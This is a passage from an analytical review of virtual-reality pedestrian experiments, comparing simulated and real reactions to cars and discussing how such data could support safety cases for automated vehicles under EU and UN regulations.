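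In the one trial that the paper describes in full, four responses during the crossing began between 1.8 and 2.5 seconds apart. Skin conductance takes one to three seconds to respond, so an earlier event could have caused a response labelled "checking the far-side traffic". Physical effort may also explain some of the rise on the road, where people hurry. Nazemi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which skin conductance correlated strongly with participants' walking speed, acceleration and distance from the vehicle.

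Rescaling gives everyone the same average, so the scores cannot show that one person was more stressed than another. Participants aged 55 to 65 scored 7.4 points higher than those aged 18 to 24, which can only mean that the older group's responses in the analysed trials stood out more from their own average. The researchers, however, conclude that younger people were calmer.

Automated cars produced about the same arousal as ordinary ones. Arousal was 0.7 points higher for automated cars with a sign on the roof and 0.8 points lower for those with an external display, but neither difference was significant. This is only weak evidence that people are equally calm in front of both, because 28 per cent of participants in the pilot trials could not clearly tell the types of vehicle apart.

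### Running, freezing and stepping back

Safety engineers have studied movement more closely than fear, because a pedestrian's posture affects the injuries that a car causes. In *Observations on Pedestrian Pre-Crash Reactions during Simulated Accidents* (2013), Soni, Robert and colleagues had volunteers walk across a projected street and surprised them with a simulated accident. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the team analysed 51 simulated accidents with 12 people aged 18 to 30 and 11 aged 60 to 75.

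The volunteers ran or jumped forward, froze, or stepped back. The younger group sped up in 60 per cent of cases, while the older group froze (38 per cent) about as often as they ran (40 per cent). Reactions took an average of 0.50 seconds in the younger group and 0.72 seconds in the older one. If the trials were split evenly between the groups, 38 per cent is only nine or ten trials, so the comparison between age groups is rough.

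People who froze raised their arms in a triangle that covered the face and head. This is the clearest sign of flinching in any of these experiments. These people knew that the car was a picture on a screen, so a simulated car can provoke a protective movement at least sometimes. The project summary gives reaction times for the whole body but not for the arms, so it is unclear whether people raised them by reflex or by choice.

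The project then put the 51 postures into a computer model of a car hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h, which calculates a head injury score. Engineers commonly treat a score of 1,000 as the limit. The standard walking posture scored 1,114. Five of the recorded postures scored higher, up to 1,327, and the other 46 scored lower. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in pedestrian injury response concerning pre-impact avoidance maneuvers*, note that injury models still mostly use standing or walking postures, although field data suggest that pedestrians often try to avoid an imminent crash.

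Nie, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested 22 men, average age 22, in a wireless headset (*Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*, 2021). They told the men that the study was about crossing streets but did not mention a collision. The men started across a four-lane road on a green light. When each man reached the middle of the second lane, an experimenter launched a car in the third lane, which ran the red light and arrived about 2.2 seconds later. In one version, stopped vehicles hid the car from view.

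In 40 trials, the men stopped or moved back 13 times, ran forward nine times and made a startled sideways step twice. In the other 16 trials they did not notice the car and kept walking. According to the abstract, 70 per cent of pedestrians avoided the collision, but this is 17 of the 24 trials in which they reacted. Those 17 are 43 per cent of all 40 trials.

Nie and colleagues also cite an analysis of real collisions in which about 66 per cent of pedestrians noticed the danger and reacted. In the headset 60 per cent reacted, but that figure includes 17 participants who escaped, whereas the real one covers only pedestrians who were hit. Of the men whom the virtual car hit, only about a third had reacted. Perhaps people react less often in a headset, but the hidden car also made many of these collisions hard to see coming. A proper comparison would need virtual encounters modelled on the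 real ones.

Men who were closer to the car's lane when they saw it were more likely to run than to step back. This may explain why most of the young volunteers in the earlier projection experiment sped up, while the Tsinghua men more often moved back. The proportions who ran or stepped back are therefore specific to the road and timing tested, and would change if the car appeared half a second sooner.

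Some of the measured times are hard to believe. Men who successfully stepped back started to move an average of 0.17 seconds after noticing the car (standard deviation 0.14 seconds), but people usually need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The men probably saw the car from the corner of an eye before the recorded moment of noticing. Nie and colleagues recommend that future experiments record gaze direction, among other data.

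Even small delays matter in such an encounter. The Tsinghua men walked at about 1 m/s, took 0.73 seconds to reverse direction and then moved back at about 1 m/s. In the 1.52 seconds that a successful step back took on average, a man would end up about 0.7 m behind the point where he started to react. In the car-park experiment near Munich, people in the headset set off 0.4 seconds late. If the man reacted that late, he would walk on for another 0.4 m and end up about 0.1 m ahead of the original point, a difference of 0.8 m, or almost half the width of a car. Nobody has tested whether the delay in setting off also affects emergency reactions. If it does, simulators will show more collisions than the road would.

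Muscle sensors can detect a reaction before the body visibly moves. Li, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Kinetic and Kinematic Features of Pedestrian Avoidance Behavior in Motor Vehicle Conflicts*, used the same Tsinghua scenes and recorded eight muscles in each leg. In two cases they describe in detail, muscle activity peaked 0.18 to 0.55 seconds before the body's acceleration did. In another case, a man raised his hands to try to stop the car. On camera this might look the same as covering his face, but he was signalling to a driver, even though the car was virtual. To identify a flinch, researchers need to know when the arms started to rise and where they went.

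### When a display tells people to jump back

External displays on cars usually help pedestrians decide whether to cross, but they could also show pedestrians which way to escape. In *Get Out of The Way!*, Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2022) tested this at Delft with 20 pairs of people who shared a virtual street. One person in each pair walked across while the other drove towards them at 30 km/h and could steer but not change speed. In some trials, arrows on the car lit up about one second before it reached the crossing to show the pedestrian which way to go.

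Without the arrows, pedestrians were moving backwards as the car passed in 5 per cent of trials in one scenario and 18 per cent in the other. With the arrows, the figures rose significantly, to 21 and 47 per cent. Collisions were rare, and their number did not change significantly. The researchers had told pedestrians to follow the arrows to stay safe, so the increase shows people obeying an instruction under time pressure. The figures without arrows are closer to what people do on their own.

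People missed the arrows in 23 per cent of the trials that used them, despite knowing about them in advance. In the first scenario, the arrows pointed the wrong way in 28 of 57 trials because the driver did not steer as the software assumed. Someone who followed such an arrow would step back towards the car. An automated car that plans its own path could avoid some of these errors, but not if it changed its plan at the last moment.

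The speed data could not have shown a flinch, because the team smoothed the pedestrians' speed with a filter that removes changes faster than about once a second, and a flinch is shorter than that. The simulator also stretched people's steps, so that 6 m in the laboratory became 10 m in the virtual street, and a step back of 0.3 m became one of 0.5 m. This let people cross a full road in a small room, but the measured distances are unsuitable for judging how far someone would get on a real road.

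The size of the room affects emergency movements in any headset. A person who knows there is a wall a few metres ahead may step back when they would sprint on a real street. Running from a car also goes against Zou and colleagues' advice to keep walks in VR short and at normal speed.

### Reactions over repeated trials

People soon learn that a virtual car cannot hurt them. Participants in the first Toronto pilot went through the same scenarios twice and began to treat the second round as a game, so the researchers kept only one round in the main experiment. Several Delft participants said they came to recognise the situations or got used to them, and one wrote that the experiment became predictable. Twelve of their 20 trials ended in a near collision, far more than people meet on a real walk.

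Nazemi and colleagues also see the wide variation in responses as a sign of habituation, the fading of a reaction with repetition. The effect of fearing an accident averaged 15 points, with a standard deviation of about 17 points between people. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one person in five responded less strongly to a likely accident than to ordinary crossing. But differences between people do not show that anyone's reaction changed over time. Testing that would require comparing each person's early and late trials, and neither they nor Bazilinskyy and colleagues report such a comparison.

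If, for example, each repetition weakens a reaction by 20 per cent, the twelfth reaction will be about 9 per cent as strong as the first, and the average of all twelve will be about 39 per cent as strong. A researcher who reported only the average might conclude that people hardly fear virtual cars, although the first one frightened them.

The Tsinghua researchers avoided most of this problem by showing each scene to each person only once, but each man still faced two surprises. The men noticed the car in 10 of 22 trials in the scene where vehicles hid it and in 14 of 18 trials in the open scene. Visibility is the obvious explanation, but if the hidden car always came first, some men may also have been watching for another one in the second scene. Testing half of the men in the opposite order would separate the two explanations.

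If each person is surprised only once, 100 reactions require 100 participants. To get more data from each person, a study could include many harmless crossings and a single dangerous one at a random point, then repeat the dangerous one several times to measure how fast the reaction fades. Even the first reaction may differ from one on a real road, because the novelty of a headset can make people more excitable, while most adults have spent years getting used to real traffic.

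### The same streets on foot and on a treadmill

The best comparison of feelings and arousal in a real place and its virtual copy is *Walking experience in real and virtual environments* (Ghanbari, Dijst and colleagues, 2026), though it did not involve crossing a road. The researchers recruited 49 adults in Luxembourg and analysed data from 47. Each participant walked about 350 m outdoors, through a pedestrian zone and then along the pavement of a busy street, and made the same walk in a headset on a treadmill that lets people turn in any direction. The researchers randomly assigned people to start outdoors or in the headset.

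Participants rated the real walk better on all six questions, which covered beauty, comfort, enjoyment, safety, relaxation and stress. The table shows the safety and stress ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the measurements from a wristband.

| Measure | Real walk | Virtual walk |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Felt stressed | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Heart rate, beats per minute | 105 | 88 |
| Background skin conductance, microsiemens | 2.0 | 6.5 |
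| Spontaneous skin responses | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Heart rate was 16 beats per minute lower in the virtual walk than outdoors, while background skin conductance was three times as high. As measures of stress, these results contradict each other, so other factors probably caused them. Walking on a treadmill takes a different amount of effort from walking outdoors, and the average temperature outside was about 15 °C. The researchers kept a laboratory window open to match the weather, but participants' bodies were still cooler outdoors, and cool skin sweats less.

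The number of spontaneous skin responses, which are brief rises with no obvious cause, was the only measure that did not differ significantly (p = 0.87). The averages are close, but the wristband failed to record this measure for eight people and the researchers did not run an equivalence test. This is weak evidence that counts of brief responses transfer better between settings than measurements of the background level. No car drove towards any of the participants, so the result does not show that a virtual car would cause as many responses as a real one.

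The virtual streets did reproduce the difference between the two parts of the walk. People felt less safe beside the busy street than in the pedestrian zone, by 1.1 points outdoors and 0.9 points in the headset. For all six ratings combined, the drop was 0.87 points outdoors and 0.65 in the headset. The confidence interval for the difference between these drops runs from −0.16 to 0.60, so the true drop in the headset could be slightly larger than the drop outdoors or only about a third as large.

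Everyone walked through the pedestrian zone first, so tiredness may have added to the difference. Ghanbari and colleagues conclude that their simulator has relative validity for comparing street designs, which is a fair reading of the ratings. The wristband data are mainly useful as a warning to researchers who study fear of cars. Unless a team controls temperature and effort, a difference in heart rate or sweating between a real road and a headset may have nothing to do with the traffic.

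### What could stand in for a real near miss

None of the experiments described here measured flinching in front of both a real and a simulated car, so they provide no grounds for treating the reactions as equivalent. Testing with a real car is ethically difficult because researchers may not drive a car at a person it might hit. If the chance of injury were one in a thousand per trial, a study with 30 people and 20 trials each would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one injury. A frightened person may also jump the wrong way and be hit by a car that would otherwise have missed them.

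The need for consent makes the problem worse. The researchers surprised the Tsinghua men by not telling them about the runaway car, a deception that carries little risk in a headset. On a real road, people would have to know about the danger to agree to it, and telling them that the car would always miss might remove the fear. In the car-park trials near Munich, people facing real cars rated a collision as less likely than people in the simulators did, which suggests that a well-run test track also reassures people.

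Video of real streets avoids the ethical problem because the researchers do not create the danger. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study in which 5 to 10 per cent of people crossing at a red light stepped back or sped up. Li and colleagues note that researchers had studied postures and movements in recordings of real accidents but had not yet measured avoidance behaviour. A team could take the positions and speeds from such a recording, rebuild the encounter in VR and compare where and when people start to move in each.

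This method would test only movement, because the people recorded would not be wearing sensors or filling in questionnaires. Researchers would also have to film a whole junction for long enough to capture both crashes and near misses, since a collection of only one would leave out either the people who got away or those who were hit.

Wearable sensors can record arousal on real streets, but researchers cannot choose when it occurs. Nazemi and colleagues describe a study in which 15 people wore a wristband and a location tracker on their walks for a week. They showed more stress around busy streets and less in parks and quiet residential areas. A week of walking may include no near misses, and wristband readings alone cannot show whether arousal came from fear of a car or the effort of climbing a steep hill.

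A test track would allow the most controlled comparison of flinching in person and in a headset. Participants would stand behind a barrier while a car drove past close by, and would see the same car pass at the same distance in the headset. Sensors on the neck and shoulders would measure how soon and how strongly the muscles tensed in each setting. Half of the participants would start on the track, and each would see only a few passes so that the reaction did not fade. The sound in the headphones would also have to match the sound recorded on the track, because the noise of a passing car can startle people as much as the sight of it.

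Such an experiment would measure reactions to a car that is clearly going to miss, which are weaker than reactions to a car that might hit. If people still flinched much less from the virtual car than from the real one, researchers would have a strong reason to distrust simulated near misses. If they flinched about as much from both, that would be encouraging, but it would not show whether people also react alike when they believe the car is about to hit them.

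## What virtual trials can contribute to safety assurance

In the European Union, a company seeking approval for a self-driving vehicle has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to the people inside or around it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument the company uses to show this. The company can use virtual crossings as direct evidence of how people react to its vehicle, or as data for programming simulated pedestrians to test the driving software.

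### What the argument needs to know about pedestrians

A company can estimate the risk to pedestrians by listing the situations its vehicle will meet and working out three numbers for each:

collisions per hour = times per hour the situation arises × chance that the pedestrian steps out × chance that the vehicle then hits them

A company can estimate its total collisions by adding up the estimates for each situation. Suppose that twice an hour a waiting pedestrian has a 3-second gap in front of an approaching vehicle. In a car park near Munich, people accepted 47 per cent of such gaps between real cars but only 23 per cent in a headset. The company should expect someone to step out 0.94 times an hour based on the real cars, but only 0.46 times based on the headset. Using the headset figure would roughly halve the estimated number of collisions in this situation, however thoroughly the company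 had tested its brakes.

VR studies can help estimate the chance that a pedestrian steps out in a given situation, but they cannot show how often that situation arises, because the researcher decides that. In the Delft experiment with escape arrows, most trials were designed to end in a near collision. Companies have to get real-world frequencies from cameras at junctions or from vehicles already in service.

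The vehicle's own signals complicate safety estimates because they change what pedestrians do. A green light on the bumper may lead people to step into the road earlier, which is dangerous if the car does not stop. In VR, a company can test a display before building it. It can also test failures that would be unethical to try with a real car, such as a light that turns green when the car is not going to stop. VR is less reliable for measuring the size of a display's effect, since comparisons with real streets disagree on whether VR exaggerates the benefit.

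### What a 0.4-second error means for a braking car

People in the headset near Munich set off about 0.4 seconds late, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 m in that time.

The EU rules include a formula for the shortest warning in which a vehicle must be able to avoid a pedestrian who starts to cross:

shortest time to collision = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration) + braking delay

For an ordinary car, the rules assume a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay equivalent to 0.25 seconds before the brakes work fully. At 50 km/h the result is 1.41 seconds, or 19.6 m.

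Suppose a person would step into the lane when a real car is 25 m away. The car is then 1.8 seconds from the person and can stop with more than 5 m to spare. If the same person steps out 0.4 seconds later in the headset, the car is 19.4 m and 1.40 seconds away and just fails to stop in time. A simulation based on the headset data would record a collision, in an encounter just outside the range where the EU formula requires the vehicle to avoid one.

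A later start can also turn a collision into a miss. Suppose a car 4 m long fails to notice a pedestrian and drives on at 50 km/h, with its nearer side 1.3 m from the kerb. A pedestrian who sets off at 1.4 m/s one second before the car arrives will be 10 cm into its path when it gets there. One who sets off 0.4 seconds later will take 0.93 seconds to reach its path, and the car will have just passed.

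A company therefore cannot treat late starts in VR as a built-in safety margin. It also cannot subtract 0.4 seconds from every start time, because the difference between simulator and road varies with the task and, in at least one experiment, with the car's speed.

### Six hundred crossings without a collision

A company might have 30 people cross a virtual street 20 times each in front of its vehicle and report that nobody was hit. If the true chance of a collision is p per crossing, the chance of seeing none in 600 independent crossings is (1 − p)^600. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

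p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

The data are compatible with one collision in every 200 crossings. Dividing 3 by the number of crossings gives almost the same rate.

A risk of 1 in 200 would be far too high on a real road. The EU rules suggest an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. If a vehicle meets ten crossing pedestrians an hour and one collision in ten is fatal, the target would allow only one collision in 10 million crossings, even if nobody else died. Demonstrating this directly would take 30 million crossings without a collision, or 50,000 studies of the same size.

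The bound of 1 in 200 is also too optimistic, because one person's crossings resemble each other. If crossings by the same person have a correlation of r, a rough formula for the equivalent number of independent crossings is

600 ÷ (1 + 19 × r)

where 19 is the number of other crossings each person makes.

| Correlation between one person's crossings | Equivalent independent crossings | Upper bound on the risk |
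|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1 | 207 | 1 in 70 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 1 in 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 10 |

Having each participant cross more times cannot make up for types of pedestrian missing from the sample. If one pedestrian in twenty tends to step out dangerously late, about one in five samples of 30 people will include no such pedestrian (0.95^30 = 0.21).

By the same arithmetic, small studies are fairly good at finding problems. If one person in twenty misreads a new signal, a study with 30 people has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A single person who walks out in front of the car as a result may be enough to justify changing the design. Before anyone had put escape arrows on a road, the Delft team found that its arrows often pointed the wrong way.

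Researchers can also stage a rare situation for every participant and estimate what happens once it arises. In 17 of 40 trials at Tsinghua University, young men avoided a virtual car that ran a red light. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of avoiding the car is about 27 to 58 per cent. This estimate is imprecise and covers only young men, but a company could multiply such a figure by how often cars run red lights on real streets. Waiting for the same event to happen by chance in a VR study could take thousands of hours.

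### Turning virtual crossings into a simulated pedestrian

A computer can simulate 30 million crossings, more than any company could recruit volunteers for, if it has a model pedestrian that behaves realistically. In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined several psychological theories to simulate a pedestrian and a driver.

The simulated pedestrian receives noisy information about the car's position, much as a person does when looking at a distant car, and combines successive observations to estimate the car's position and speed. The program then calculates how good or bad each possible change of walking speed would be, depending on who goes first and what the driver is likely to do. The pedestrian changes speed only when the accumulated evidence for a change passes a threshold.

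The team wanted the model to reproduce five habits of people in real traffic. For example, drivers sometimes brake harder than they need to, to invite a pedestrian to cross, and pedestrians often start to cross before a car that is giving way has stopped. Pedestrians also slow down before crossing in front of a car that is far enough away. In the model, they hesitate because their information is noisy. This uncertainty makes crossing less attractive, because a pedestrian gains little if the car is half a second further away than it looks but could be killed if it is half a second closer. Only a version that included all the theories reproduced all five habits.

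Markkula and colleagues then compared the model with people's behaviour in simulators. In a projection room, 60 people made 7,200 decisions about crossing between approaching cars. When the car gave way, some people crossed early and others waited until it had almost stopped. The model reproduced this split only when it both combined observations over time and accumulated evidence before acting. In another experiment, 32 pairs of people, one driving and one walking, met 1,280 times in total in a shared virtual street. The model predicted well how often the pedestrian went first, given how many seconds away the car was and whether there was a zebra crossing.

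The researchers used the projection-room data to choose between versions of the model, but they did not adjust its numbers to fit either experiment, which makes the agreement more impressive. But both experiments took place in simulators, so the agreement shows only that the model behaves like people in a simulator. The five habits partly address this problem because they come from real traffic, but they are too broad to determine when a person starts walking to within half a second. The earlier comparison of linked pairs in a simulator with road users in a British city does not provide start times from real traffic either.

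A simulator's delay could easily end up inside a model of this kind. Leaving out the noise, the program updates the accumulated value of an action as follows:

new value = (1 − Δt/T) × old value + (Δt/T) × current estimate

Here Δt is the length of a time step, and T sets how slowly evidence builds up. If crossing suddenly becomes worthwhile, and the pedestrian sets off once the accumulated value reaches half of the current estimate, the delay is about 0.69 × T, or 0.35 seconds when T is 0.5 seconds. To match people who start 0.4 seconds later, a programmer would have to raise T to about 1.1 seconds. The simulated pedestrian would then be slow in every situation, including emergencies, where nobody has measured whether people in simulators are also late.

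Markkula and colleagues conclude that realistic models for testing automated vehicles are "not within easy reach". Their own model covers one driver and one pedestrian, and some versions got stuck and never moved off. They consider machine learning a natural alternative, but warn that training a program to copy people's paths as closely as possible does not guarantee that it will interact with others as people do.

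*Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It limits the program's vision and movement to make them more human. The first model reproduces how crossing decisions in a headset experiment depended on the car's speed and the time left before it arrived, which Wang interprets as a sensible adaptation to imprecise vision. In Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, however, speed affected the time people allowed themselves in the headset but not on the street, so a model built on headset data may partly reproduce effects of the headset. A later model, in which a pedestrian and a driver both learn, passes a stronger test by closely matching recordings of real traffic.

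The thesis ends by testing a complete driving system in CARLA, the simulator that the Alcalá team used for its virtual crosswalk. The car met either CARLA's standard pedestrian, which follows fixed rules, or a more human-like one based on the work of Markkula and colleagues. In both cases, the car's and the pedestrian's actions affected each other's situation. The human-like pedestrian accepted gaps more realistically, and the car braked more smoothly in front of it. A company that tested its braking only against the rule-based pedestrian might therefore tune it for encounters that rarely happen with people.

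Wang also searched for combinations of pedestrian characteristics and arrival times that led to dangerous encounters, then used them to adjust the car's braking, which made the encounters safer and more efficient. The search is a good way to find weaknesses, but it does not show how often they would matter on a road. The improvement also depends on how accurate the simulated pedestrian is. If it always started crossing 0.4 seconds later than real people do, the braking could end up tuned to the wrong behavior. Testing the adjusted car against a different pedestrian model and against recordings of real crossings would help detect this.

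### What the rules require of virtual evidence

A separate part of the EU regulation covers when an authority can trust a simulation. It requires the manufacturer to document the simulation software, check it for errors and compare its results with real-world results. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds for this comparison but must justify them. The authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests.

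These rules do not cover experiments on pedestrians. The only human participant they define is a driver in a driving simulator, who helps test how people and the automation work together. The models they list for validation include the cameras and other sensors, the steering and brakes, the road and the weather, and "road user interaction". A VR study of pedestrians would therefore not fall under the rules by itself, but a simulated pedestrian based on its data would if the manufacturer used it to test the vehicle. The table applies some of the requirements to such a pedestrian.

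| The manufacturer must | For a pedestrian model based on VR data, this would mean |
|---|---|
| Document the data behind the model and their quality | Reporting who took part, with what equipment and in what task |
| Justify the accepted difference between simulation and reality | Comparing the pedestrian's start times with those on a real road |
| Give the uncertainty in important values that it estimates | Calculating it from the number of people, not the number of trials |
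| State how much random models vary, and be able to repeat a run exactly | Storing the random numbers behind each simulated crossing |
| Add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty | Testing pedestrians who start earlier and later than the average |

Justifying the difference between VR and reality would be the hardest part, because it requires the road data that VR was supposed to replace. However, one comparison on a test track could support many later simulations, provided that they stayed within the speeds, gaps and age groups tested in that comparison.

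The physical tests in the EU rules don't require knowledge of how people react. They use pedestrian targets that may stand still in the lane or cross it at 5 km/h, and these don't reproduce human behaviour such as hesitating or misreading a light. The rules also require vehicles travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid any pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact.

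In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for cars that park themselves and lifted the limit on their numbers. It left the credibility rules for simulation unchanged. Other fully automated vehicles can still use a scheme that allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each type a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran eight hours a day, they would have to go almost seven years without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they met the indicative target. Simulation will therefore remain part of the safety argument for a long time.

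The United Nations has written its own rules, for use well beyond Europe. According to UN News (2026), the common requirements adopted in June 2026 oblige manufacturers to run an audited safety management system and show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as relying on safety assurance instead of fixed performance figures, with evidence from test tracks, real roads and simulation. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also describe rules that depend more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals relevant to the vehicle.

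Draft UN Regulation No. 185, the part of the package that covers vehicle approval, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

UN News and Sidley both treat credibility as a quality of the test tools. Further guidance may clarify how the rules apply to evidence about people. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes guidance that was still a draft in mid-2026 and was intended to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide. The responsible working group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes interactions with other road users.

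Britain is still completing its rules for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves the technical requirements to later regulations. For ordinary vehicles, *The Road Vehicles and Non-Road Mobile Machinery (Type-Approval)* (2022) updates the conditions under which manufacturers and test organisations may use virtual testing. Those conditions cover calculations that replace physical tests of a vehicle, so they are little help in judging a study of pedestrians. The UK also belongs to the UN agreement, so Regulation No. 185 would take effect there unless the government opts out.

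### Who is missing from the samples

A safety argument has to cover everyone who might step into the road, but most comparisons between real and simulated cars used young adults. The Alcalá study included people up to age 62 but had only 18 participants.

Leaving out other age groups affects how well a company can program its vehicle. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.5 seconds, but someone who walks at 0.8 m/s needs 4.4 seconds. A vehicle programmed for the faster walker may set off again too early. A child who runs at 10 km/h reaches the car's path in half the time of a target moving at 5 km/h. When a pedestrian moves faster than 5 km/h, the EU rules accept that a vehicle may only be able to make the collision less severe, not avoid it. VR studies could show how often children run in a given situation, which would help companies decide how far beyond the required tests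 to go.

Researchers have tested children in VR but have not compared the results with how children cross a real road. A company therefore cannot tell how much of the children's riskier crossing reflects their usual behaviour and how much results from a headset that does not fit them.

*Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* (Wiczorek and Protzak, 2022) is one of the few studies that used both VR and a real street. It tested a warning aid for people aged 65 and over in Berlin. The aid sits on a walking frame, detects the kerb and vibrates cuffs on the user's upper arms to remind them to stop and look for traffic. Twenty-three people tried a simulated version in an HTC Vive headset while pushing a real walking frame that also appeared in the virtual street. Another test, with 26 people, took place on a real street with little traffic.

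In VR, people turned their heads 7.9 times per trial with the aid and 6.5 times without it (p = 0.03). They also looked around more with the aid on the real street, though the difference was only marginally significant. The results for stopping did not carry over to the street. In VR, people stopped an average of 2.2 times with the aid and 1.6 times without it. In the paper's summary, this difference is described as significant, but the p-value in the analysis is 0.07. On the street, the researchers found no difference in how long people took to approach the road, which should have increased if the aid had made many of them stop.

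Opinions also changed between the two tests. In VR, about 70 per cent agreed that the aid increases safety, but after the street test most people reported no advantage and did not intend to buy one. A study in VR alone would have made the aid look more useful than it was. However, the tests differed in that the virtual aid never made a mistake, the laboratory floor had nothing to trip over, and half of the virtual trials included cars. Any of these might explain why people behaved differently, and with such small groups some of the differences could be due to chance.

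Virtual studies may also select the fittest older people. The Berlin participants, aged 65 to 83, practised in the headset for 10 to 20 minutes before the experiment and then crossed 36 times. People who tire quickly, become confused or feel sick in a headset are less likely to sign up or finish, and they may be the ones who have most trouble crossing in front of a real car. Researchers could at least report how many people declined or dropped out, and why.

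People with disabilities appear mainly in studies of particular eye conditions, such as the one by Postuma and colleagues, which did not include a real street. Wheelchair users sit lower than people who are standing, so a parked car can hide them and an approaching vehicle from each other. A simulator that shows everyone the street from a height of 1.80 m, as the Delft film did, would not reproduce this problem.

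Blind pedestrians need a different kind of simulator because they judge traffic by sound. They could not detect a virtual car with no engine noise, like the one in the Munich experiment with a hidden driver. An electric automated car at low speed may be hard to hear on a real street too, so a company could play recordings of its own vehicle through a ring of loudspeakers and ask blind participants when they would set off. The company would still have to check the loudspeakers against a real car on a test track, because small errors in loudness or direction could change when people think the road is clear.
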